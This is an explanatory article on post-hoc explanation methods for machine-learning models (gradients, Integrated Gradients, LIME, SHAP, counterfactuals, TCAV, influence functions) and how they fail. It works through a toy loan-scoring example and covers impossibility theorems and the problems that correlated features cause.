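# When explanations of black-box models fail, and how to find out before release

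## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what counts as a failure?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of how a machine-learning model behaves, produced by a separate procedure after training. Engineers use these explanations to find errors in models, companies use them to justify decisions to customers, and auditors use them to look for hidden flaws. The models are mostly neural networks and large collections of decision trees, whose calculations are too long for a person to follow. The best-known methods appeared between 2013 and 2017.

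Suppose a bank refuses a loan and tells the applicant that the most important reason was her length of employment, followed by her income. Such lists are routine in the United States, where creditors must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on these notices, adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. Ranking length of employment first could mean several things. It could be the feature on which she falls furthest behind other applicants, the one for which a small change would move her score the most, or the one that would need the smallest change for her to get the loan. It could also be a reason that bank staff find sensible but that played no part in the score. Any of these can be true while the others are false, and explanation methods differ in which of them they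 produce.

The bank's scoring system is a black-box model if people can observe its outputs but cannot follow its workings, either because the bank hides them or because they are too complex. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, distinguish models that are opaque to their developers from models that are opaque to experts in the field of application or to ordinary users. A formula that the bank's engineers understand may therefore still be a black box to the applicant. A local explanation explains the output for one input, here one application. Many local explanations are feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its contribution to the output.

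### Methods that score the input features

A toy scoring rule makes the methods easy to compare, because a reader can check every answer by hand. Suppose the bank's score is the applicant's income in thousands of pounds plus five times her years in her present job, and the pass mark is 50. She earns £30,000 and has been in the job for one year, so she scores 35. The average applicant earns £40,000, has been in the job for four years and scores 60.

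The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each feature changes slightly. For the toy rule it is 1 point per £1,000 of income and 5 points per year of employment, and it is the same for every applicant because the rule is linear. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to image classifiers. Close to a given image $I_0$, the score $S_c$ for a class $c$ is roughly linear in the pixels:

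$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A small change to a pixel alters the score most where $|w|$ is largest. A saliency map shows $|w|$ as brightness, and computing one takes a single backward pass through the network.

A gradient describes the model at one point only. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat after that. At $x=2$ its gradient is zero. That is correct for small changes around 2, but it would be wrong to conclude that $x$ had no effect on the output, because the output would have been 0 if $x$ had been 0.

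Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$, a reference input chosen for comparison, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the method credits $x$ with the full change of 1. For images, the baseline is often an all-black picture. In the loan case, if the baseline is the average applicant, income receives −10 and employment −15, which together account for the 25 points by which she trails the average. If the baseline is instead a person with no income and no time in the job, the same formula gives +30 and +5. Both sets of attributions are correct, but the reader needs to know the baseline to interpret them.

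LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no gradients at all. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any classifier that a user can query. The procedure first describes the input as a set of parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image, and marks each part 1 for present or 0 for absent. It then makes many altered copies by switching parts off at random, and runs the model on every copy. Copies close to the original count for more: each has the weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. Finally LIME fits a linear model $g$, with at most $K$ features, that makes the weighted error

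$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

as small as it can. Here $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros for a copy and $z$ is the same copy in the form that the model takes as input. The weights of $g$ are the explanation.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIME recovers a linear model's own coefficients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin acknowledged two limits of LIME. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of present and absent patches can express what it is doing. If the model curves sharply even close to the input, there may be no linear model that fits it, although the size of the error can serve as a warning.

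SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. Write $v(S)$ for the expected score when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and $F$ for the set of all features. The value for feature $i$ is

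$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in expected score when feature $i$ joins the features already known. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With two features there are two orderings, so each bracket counts for one half. For the toy rule, putting average values in place of whatever is unknown, the expected scores are:

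| Features known | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 40 + 20 = 60 |
| Income only | 30 + 20 = 50 |
| Employment only | 40 + 5 = 45 |
| Both | 30 + 5 = 35 |

Income receives ½[(50 − 60) + (35 − 45)] = −10, and employment receives ½[(45 − 60) + (35 − 50)] = −15. The two must sum to the total change, 35 − 60 = −25. For any linear model with independent features, the calculation simplifies to $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \mathrm{E}[x_i])$, the weight times the feature's difference from its average. Calculating these values is one way to produce the list in the bank's letter, with employment first.

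Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP values are the only additive attributions with three properties: they sum to the output, they give nothing to absent features, and they never fall when a change to the model makes a feature count for more. The proof assumes some way of filling in the absent features, and SHAP has two, which give different results when features are correlated. Sensible requirements also don't lead everyone to the same method. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is 0 and 0, and the actual input is 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input. The first number is always the smaller along that line, so it gets all the credit, 1 against 0. The Shapley rule instead raises the numbers one at a time and averages over both orders. The minimum increases only when the second of them is raised, so each number gets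 ½. Sundararajan and colleagues, who worked through this example, conceded that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. They had also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, but that other sets of axioms do single out the method.

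### Counterfactuals, concepts and training examples

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. The standard example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*: an applicant on £30,000 learns that the lender would have approved the loan at £45,000. To find such a statement, a program searches for an input $x'$ that reaches the target output $y'$ and stays as close as possible to the original:

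$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x,x'), \qquad d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

Raising $\lambda$ forces the search towards the target. $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, which measures how much that feature varies in the data, so a given change counts for less in a feature that varies widely. This distance also favours answers that alter only a few features.

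Under the toy rule, the applicant would pass with £15,000 more income or three more years in the job. Which change counts as smaller depends on the deviation of each feature. If the deviations are £10,000 and three years, the distances are 1.5 for income and 1 for employment, so the smaller change is the extra years in the job. If most applicants have spent about the same time in their jobs, and the deviation for employment is only one year, the distance for employment becomes 3 and the smaller change is the extra income, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

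*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) contrasts counterfactuals with the lists of principal reasons used under American credit law. A list of principal reasons is closer to a justification because it shows the applicant which factors weighed most against her, whether or not she can change them. A counterfactual is advice for her next application, and it may omit a factor that weighed heavily against her if something else was easier to change.

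Input features are often a poor vocabulary for people, who think in terms of stripes or wheels and not of pixels. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, lets the user supply the vocabulary. The user collects pictures of a concept, say stripes, along with a set of random pictures, and runs both through the network. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations, the numbers inside the network at some layer $l$. The direction at right angles to its dividing boundary is the concept vector $v_C^l$. For an image $x$ and a class $k$, such as zebra, the sensitivity to the concept is

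$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)\cdot v_C^l$$

where $f_l(x)$ are the activations and $h_{l,k}$ is the rest of the network, from layer $l$ to the class score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which this number is positive, that is, for which a small step towards "stripes" raises the zebra score. Unlike the other methods here, it describes a whole class of inputs. Since any random set of pictures also yields some vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, against different random sets and keep only concepts whose scores differ significantly from 0.5.

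It is also possible to trace an output back to the data that shaped the model. What would the model have predicted if one training example had been missing? Retraining without each example in turn would take far too long, so Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the effect by calculus:

$$\mathcal{I} = -\,q_{\text{test}}^\top\, H^{-1}\, q_z$$

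The loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The vector $q_z$ holds the rates at which the loss on training example $z$ changes with each model parameter, $q_{\text{test}}$ holds the same rates for the test case, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing example $z$ from a training set of $n$ changes the loss on the test case by about $-\mathcal{I}/n$. The derivation assumes that training reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss, an assumption that neural networks do not satisfy. Sign conventions vary between papers. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score marks an example whose removal should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. For the loan, an influence ranking would list the past borrowers whose records most affected this score. A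 bank could use it to look for wrongly entered records, but it would be of very little use to the applicant.

A language model can also write a self-explanation, which is its own account of how it reached an answer. Researchers can also try to explain a network by reading its activations and working out which components carry out which steps.

### Three kinds of failure

An explanation can fail by describing the model incorrectly. It can also be accurate but irrelevant to the end task, which is the question or decision someone is using it for. Even an accurate and relevant explanation can lead its reader to a wrong conclusion.

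Suppose the bank trains a text generator on reasons that loan officers wrote in the past, and the generator gives "short credit history" as a reason. This reason is plainly false, even if it sounds sensible, because the toy rule does not use credit history. American rules forbid such reasons, since the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary requires reasons to accurately describe factors the creditor actually considered or scored. Explanations can also fail in subtler ways when a method's assumptions do not hold, as when LIME fits a straight line to a model whose output follows a curve.

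The same commentary permits reasons that are true but nearly empty. A creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. An applicant learns little from that about what to do next. Günther and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which an explanation is correct but reveals hardly more about the model than the prediction already did. They call an explanation informative only if it narrows down what the model could be.

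The third failure is harder to spot because every statement in the explanation is accurate. Suppose the bank writes that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. Under the toy rule this is correct, since 45 + 5 = 50. The applicant finds a new job at £45,000 and applies again. Her time in the job is now zero, so her score is 45 and the bank refuses her again. Barocas and colleagues use income and length of employment to make the point that a counterfactual holds every other feature fixed, whereas actions in the world often change several at once. The bank's figure can also be too high. If she stays in her current job for two more years, a raise of only £5,000 will be enough, since 35 + 15 = 50.

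The counterfactual method was only part of the reason for her second refusal. If the bank scored income and ignored employment, the letter would have been sound advice. A loan officer who knows that starting a new job resets an applicant's length of employment would have understood the same sentence correctly. Whether an explanation fails also depends on the end task. For example, an auditor may want to know whether the bank's decisions depend on race. Wachter and colleagues note that if the nearest counterfactual changes a person's race, then the decision for that person depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the decision was independent of race, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the dependencies. So the statement about £45,000, which the applicant found relevant, is no use to the auditor, and an auditor who treats it as evidence that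 race played no part has been misled.

The reasons given also depend on the comparison data. The American commentary allows at least two ways of choosing reasons from a scoring system. A bank can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. Compared with all applicants, she loses 15 points on employment and 10 on income, so employment comes first. If those who just passed have an average income of £40,000 and an average of two years in the job, for a score of 50, she loses 5 points on employment and 10 on income compared with them, so income comes first. Both lists are accurate for their comparison groups, but an applicant who does not know which group the bank used may try to improve the wrong factor.

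Whether an explanation method fails therefore depends on the model and data it is applied to, the end task, and the user. Good results elsewhere are weak evidence that a method will work in a new setting, and a method that failed elsewhere may still work there.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

People tend to judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them, which is a poor guide to whether it is true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. The invented "short credit history" is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation can also seem implausible. The American commentary gives "age of automobile" as a reason that a creditor must disclose if the system used it, even if the applicant cannot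 see what a car's age has to do with repaying a loan.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning.

An explanation can help people make better decisions without describing how the model reached its answer, so an evaluator needs to check more than whether explanations help. An imaginary system from the same paper highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights describe nothing in the model's reasoning. The example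 doesn't depend on the system knowing when the answer is wrong, because any correlation between sensible-looking highlights and correct answers would have some of the same effect. The system is useful to someone who only needs to decide when to accept an answer, but it doesn't help an engineer find out why the model errs.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue. Without human judgement, faithfulness has to be tested indirectly, for example by deleting the words an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. These tests make different assumptions,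 and their results can vary across tasks and models, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, so the two will differ somewhere, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that strictly faithful explanations will probably never be found. They would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for judging the tone of film reviews but not for answering questions. Even high faithfulness protects only against false statements. The letter about £45,000 described the bank's rule correctly but still failed.

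## Can a local explanation describe any model, however complex?

The bank's toy rule was linear, and the common attribution methods all correctly describe how a linear model's output changes with a feature. But engineers mostly need explanations of models whose output can rise with a feature for some inputs and fall with it for others. Since 2022, researchers have proved several theorems about how little some methods can reveal about such models. The theorems hold when the calculation is exact and the provider is honest, so better software would not remove the problem.

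Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients and a common way of calculating SHAP values, approximate the model with a simpler function around the input. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the approximation's error. The theorems concern how much such an approximation can reveal about a highly nonlinear model.

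### Opposite models with the same attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline or, if the baseline is a distribution of inputs, minus the average output over that distribution. SHAP is both complete and linear, and so is Integrated Gradients if the model is smooth enough.

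Linearity concerns models that are sums of separate functions, one for each feature, so that $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, where each function may be curved. A method is linear if it gives each feature the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Together, the two properties determine the attributions for every model of this kind. Feature $j$ must receive $f_j(x_j) - \mathrm{E} f_j(X_j)$, which is the function's value at the input minus its average over the baseline. This attribution does not depend on the function's slope at the input.

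A model with one feature, $f(x)=x^2-x$, outputs 0 at $x=1$. If the baseline is two equally likely inputs, $\pm\sqrt{0.6}$ (about ±0.77), the outputs there are about −0.17 and 1.37. Their average is 0.6, so every complete method must give the feature −0.6 when explaining the output at $x=1$. But the slope there is $2x-1=+1$. Raising the feature to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11, and lowering it to 0.9 lowers the output to −0.09. A user who wanted a higher output and took −0.6 to mean that the feature was too high would lower the feature, which would lower the output. The attribution is correct as a comparison with the baseline, but the user wanted to know the effect of a change.

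Similar formulas often fail in the same way. Suppose the model is $ax^2-x$ and $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. With the same baseline, the sign of the attribution contradicts the slope whenever $a$ lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens in about 30% of draws. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the error rate stays between 25% and 50% for powers higher than two and a range of baselines.

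Their main theorem covers much richer models, and they state it in the language of hypothesis testing. The user has a question with two candidate answers, for example whether the output rises or falls when feature $j$ increases by up to $\delta$. One answer is the null hypothesis and the other is the alternative. The user sees only the attribution and applies some rule $h$ that turns it into a probability of rejecting the null. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the null, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin scores ½ on both. One who always rejects has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. The theorem is that for any complete and linear method, and any rule at all,

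$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than guessing.

The proof builds two models that behave in opposite ways near the input but receive the same attribution. Suppose the input is 0, the question concerns changes of up to 1, and the baseline is a single input at 3. Let one model rise from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then fall in a straight line back to 0 at 3. Let the other fall from 0 to −1, then climb back to 0 at 3. Both output 0 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so both receive an attribution of 0. Changing a model's output at 3 can produce any other attribution without changing its behaviour near the input. Any rule the user applies to the attribution therefore rejects the null with the same probability $p$ for both models. Specificity is at most $1-p$ and sensitivity at most $p$, which gives the inequality. By linearity, the argument extends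 to models with many features, since the functions for the other features can be flat.

For the construction to work, the baseline must put some weight outside the range the user is asking about, and a single training example or an all-black image is enough for that. The class of possible models must also include functions made by joining straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks of moderate size can represent.

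Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure. The theorem shows that a value near zero is also compatible with a model that reacts strongly to the criterion. This does not make the conclusion false, but the researchers needed other evidence for it. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou, 2026) reports a related defect in Shapley values and LIME. Even when features are independent, both methods can credit a feature that does not influence the output and has no statistical connection with any feature that does.

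### Do trained networks behave this badly?

Because specificity and sensitivity are determined by the worst-case model, a single badly behaved function is enough to make both low. Training on real data may rarely produce such functions. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledged that their theory does not settle this question and ran experiments to see how ordinary networks behave.

The experiments used five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and the origins of wines, and three image datasets. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test examples. They used the attributions to judge whether raising a feature would give a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, as it would be if the network relied on a shortcut. To find the true answers, they made 20 copies of each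 example, varying one feature by up to a tenth of its range in either direction, and ran the network on the copies.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with a baseline that set each feature to its minimum, and a user could not have known this in advance.

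These results are good evidence that the theorem applies beyond contrived cases, because nobody designed the networks to defeat the methods. They are weaker evidence about saliency maps as people use them. The image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, but people usually look at whole regions. A map might mark the right region even if it is useless for any one pixel. Gradients worked better on the tabular networks, which were small. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that small networks learn fairly simple functions, which would explain the better results, but they did not test this.

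Gradients also have an advantage in principle, because the questions concerned changes close to the input. For small enough changes, a gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even then, because they still depend on the model's behavior at a distant baseline. But how small the changes must be depends on how quickly the gradient changes near the input, which a user can't tell from the gradient at one point.

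### What an explanation rules out

The work of Günther and colleagues on informative explanations makes this difficulty precise. They start from a class $\mathcal{F}$ of models that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of questions. Learning the prediction $f(x_0)$ narrows the class to the models that give the same output at $x_0$, which they call $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. Learning the explanation narrows it further, to the models that would also have received that explanation, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. Ruling out a few models is not enough, because the remaining ones may be just as varied as before. They therefore compare the two sets by their Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is:

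$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathrm{E}\left[\,\sup_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\; \frac{s_1\,g(x_1)+\dots+s_n\,g(x_n)}{n}\right]$$

To calculate the Rademacher complexity $R_n(\mathcal{F})$ of a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$, we draw $n$ inputs at random and label each one $s_i = +1$ or $-1$ by tossing a coin. We then pick the function $f$ in the class whose outputs best match the labels, scored by the mean of $s_i f(x_i)$, and average this score over many repetitions. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a class that can match any set of labels scores 1. A class with only one function scores 0, because its outputs don't depend on the coin tosses. An explanation is informative if $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}})$ is strictly smaller than $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$.

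If the applicant knows that the bank's rule is linear, the prediction and the gradient together determine the whole rule. If she knows only that the rule is differentiable, the gradient is not informative. She can take any function that matches the coin tosses and bend it inside a tiny neighbourhood of her application until it has the required gradient there. None of the random inputs falls inside that neighbourhood, so the altered function matches the tosses as well as before. The same argument works for a rule that is almost linear but has small, steep ripples, because its gradient at one point depends almost entirely on the ripples. Limiting both the rule's slope and how fast the slope changes makes the gradient informative, but limiting the slope alone does not.

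Results for other methods, including anchors, follow a similar pattern. An anchor is a rule such as "income above £40,000 and at least three years in the job". Most or all inputs that satisfy the rule get the same decision as the input being explained.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or a polynomial of any degree | slope and curvature have known limits |
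| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | always, if the rule covers a region that real inputs fall into |
| Some input with a different decision | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth has a known limit |
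| The nearest input with a different decision | – | always, for the classes in this table |

The last two rows distinguish the counterfactuals that programs find from the textbook definition. If a bank could guarantee that £45,000 was the nearest change that would reverse its decision, the applicant would also learn that every smaller change would fail. Practical programs cannot guarantee this because they stop searching once they find a nearby input.

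The result is more surprising for SHAP than for gradients, because SHAP uses the model's outputs over much of the input space. It holds because the SHAP values for an applicant depend only on the overall average and on inputs that share at least one feature value with hers. A deep tree can match the coin tosses inside cells so small that they avoid all of those inputs, and still produce the required SHAP values outside them. The result holds even for additive models, which are sums of one-feature functions, if each function is a deep tree. If her income of £30,000 contributed −10, SHAP correctly gives that value, but a function that changes abruptly could contribute +10 at £31,000.

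How much these theorems matter in practice depends on what the user already knows. They assume the user knows only that the model is some differentiable function, but an engineer who trained it knows more. The restrictions also leave room for nontrivial models, such as the accurate image classifiers with low curvature that Günther and colleagues cite. However, their measure only distinguishes some information from none, and they leave open how low the curvature must be for a gradient to be useful. An informative explanation may still be useless for a particular task, because the theorems do not establish what the information is about.

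### Explanations that hold over a region

In 2025 Günther and colleagues found it hard to imagine that local post-hoc explanations, in their current form, were suitable for audits or high-risk uses. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) suggests as a remedy that whoever provides an explanation should also state the region over which it holds.

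Their loan example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card advises a refused applicant to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that the advice holds for any larger sum as long as she does not open a current account, that her housing and other loans make no difference, and that a new job or another dependant might change the decision. They proved that a counterfactual is informative if and only if it comes with a region of this kind around either the suggested change or the applicant herself. A card for the toy bank's letter about £45,000 would have had to add that the offer held only if the applicant had been in her job for at least a year, which is the fact she needed.

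SHAP needs a different kind of card. In another example, a doctor plots a heart disease model's SHAP values for age across 50 similar patients. The values rise with age, so the doctor concludes that the model would predict a higher risk for an older patient. But when Günther and colleagues raised one patient's age and kept everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell. The plot shows only the share of the prediction that SHAP assigns to age, and the shares of other features can also change with age. For example, if the model treats chest pain during exercise as dangerous only at certain ages, SHAP assigns some of the effect of ageing to chest pain.

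Their card changes the age of every patient in the group and shows the largest and smallest resulting change in risk beside the plot. If the gap between them is wide, the doctor should not use the plot to predict how the model's risk estimate changes with age. In an additive model, the gap disappears and the plot shows this change exactly. An approximate version holds for models that are not additive overall. Suppose there are $d$ features and, within the region, each SHAP value depends almost entirely on its own feature, with an average leftover variance of at most $\varepsilon$. Then some additive model matches the original in that region with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$. The bound grows quickly with the number of features, so it is most useful when there are few.

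Amoukou also works with regions, but divides the whole input space into regions where the same features matter and then measures importance within each one. Both proposals depend on how well someone can check a region. With a decision tree, the provider can read the boundaries from the tree's splits. The band on the SHAP card comes from a sample of patients, so it is an estimate and not a guarantee.

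### Similar applicants, opposite advice

People often expect similar applicants to receive similar explanations, and Günther and colleagues show that this stability can make an explanation informative. However, explanations that advise people how to change a decision cannot always be stable. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some continuous models, no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust. An attribution provides recourse if it points towards a change that the person can make and that has the desired effect. It is robust if small differences between people never cause a sudden jump in the attribution.

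The conflict appears even in the model $f(x)=x^2$. Suppose each person wants to raise their output by at least 1 and can move by at most 2 in either direction. Someone at 1 has to move right, because moving left by 2 only takes them to −1, where the output is the same. Someone at −1 has to move left for the same reason. People between −0.75 and 0.75 can succeed in either direction. The attribution must therefore be negative at −1 and positive at 1. A robust attribution also has no jumps, so it must be zero somewhere in between. A person at that point gets no advice, although they could succeed by moving either way. SmoothGrad gives $2x$ for this model, so it gives no advice to the person at 0.

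One author had struggled to get a Dutch railway card because a website kept rejecting his photograph, which inspired a more practical example. In the example, an automatic check accepts a portrait only if the squared difference in average brightness between person and background is large enough. For one rejected picture, every method tested gave a map with the same value for every pixel. Making the background darker would have solved the problem, but nobody could have learned that from the maps.

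This theorem applies to every attribution method and to counterfactuals, whereas the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers only complete and linear methods. However, the conflict here arises only near points where the right advice changes direction, while their theorem holds at any input. Both requirements can be met if the model is linear, or more generally if the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between two accepted inputs never leaves the set. Each rejected applicant then has a single nearest accepted point, which moves smoothly as the applicant's details change.

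Fokkema and colleagues would prioritize recourse over robustness, and they suggest listing every direction that works instead of choosing one. For the photograph, this would mean advising the user to make the background either darker or lighter. Some jumps between similar cases reflect correct advice, so an evaluator should not treat every jump as a fault.

### Asking the model directly

A user with a precise question can often skip the explanation and run the model on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues worked out what this costs when the question is whether the output depends on a feature at all. Suppose the model's slope never exceeds $L$, and the tester wants to detect any change of at least $\varepsilon$ in the output as the feature varies over a range of length $\delta$. The tester tries $n$ random values and reports a dependence if the output moves. This test never gives a false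 alarm, and its sensitivity is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

The limit on the slope makes this possible. If the output moves by $\varepsilon$ somewhere, it cannot return to its old value at once, so a random trial can detect the change over a range of values. With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, each trial detects the change with probability 0.4, so five trials give a sensitivity of 92%.

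The number of evaluations needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires roughly 20,000 evaluations. Raising 0.4 to the tenth power gives a chance of about 1 in 9,500 per trial, which would account for a figure of that size. That many evaluations is practical for most models. Their SHAP calculations for tabular data averaged over 100 training examples and 500 sets of features, which can come to 50,000 evaluations for one explanation. The same blind search would be infeasible for a hundred pixels.

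A tester who suspects something specific needs far fewer trials. To find out whether a network reacts to a hospital tag on an X-ray, an engineer can remove the tag from a few hundred images and compare the outputs, provided the edited images still look like real ones. But direct querying requires someone to think of the question first. The guarantee also depends on knowing the limit $L$, which a tester may have to assume if the developer does not supply it. Knowing $L$ does not exempt SHAP or Integrated Gradients from the impossibility theorem, which still holds for models with limited slopes.

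### Using a model that needs no explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further and argued that developers should train models people can follow, such as short lists of rules or point scores, instead of attaching explanations to black boxes afterwards. In her view, these post-hoc explanations are often unfaithful or leave out too much detail. A perfectly faithful one would have to reproduce the model, which would make the original unnecessary. She also disputed that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features such as a credit history.

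The later theorems support part of this argument. SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees, which a person can usually read without it. But a neural network with low curvature is simple enough for gradients to be informative and still far too complicated for anyone to read.

The usual objection to Rudin's advice is that following it means giving up accuracy. Post-hoc methods became popular because they work with any model, so developers can use them without that loss. Rudin's reply is strongest for tabular data and weaker for images and free text, where single pixels and words mean little and the best models are large neural networks. Her advice also doesn't help an outside auditor, who has to examine whatever model the company has chosen.

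Interpretable models can also have some of the problems in this section. Fokkema and colleagues point out that adding one squared feature to a linear model is enough to bring back the conflict between recourse and robustness. The toy bank's rule was easy to read, but the bank's letter still misled the applicant. If the bank had published the rule, she could have checked the advice herself, but she would still have had to realise that a new job would reset her years of employment.

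## What goes wrong when input features are correlated?

Several common explanation methods alter some of a model's inputs and record how the output changes. This is safe if the features are independent, because any combination of their values could then occur. But real features usually depend on each other. For example, older applicants have often spent longer in their jobs. To estimate the effect of age for a 22-year-old, SHAP keeps her age and fills in other features from other people's records, so it may run the model on a 22-year-old who has been in her job for 30 years. The model's score for this impossible applicant then becomes part of the explanation.

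The problem is clearest when engineers calculate one feature from others. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset with two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a third that is their product, $X_3 = X_1X_2$. If a case has $x_1=2$ and $x_2=3$, then $x_3$ must be 6. To find the expected output when only the first two features are known, SHAP draws values of $X_3$ from the whole dataset, so it may run the model on (2, 3, −1). No real case can have these values, and almost every other draw also produces an impossible case.

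These inputs are off-distribution, meaning unlike the data the model was trained on. How much harm they do depends on the model. The toy bank's rule gives sensible scores even to impossible applicants, because the same straight line continues outside the data. A neural network need not continue the same pattern there, so two networks can agree on every real case and differ widely on (2, 3, −1). Their explanations will then differ because of outputs that nobody will ever use.

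### Two versions of SHAP

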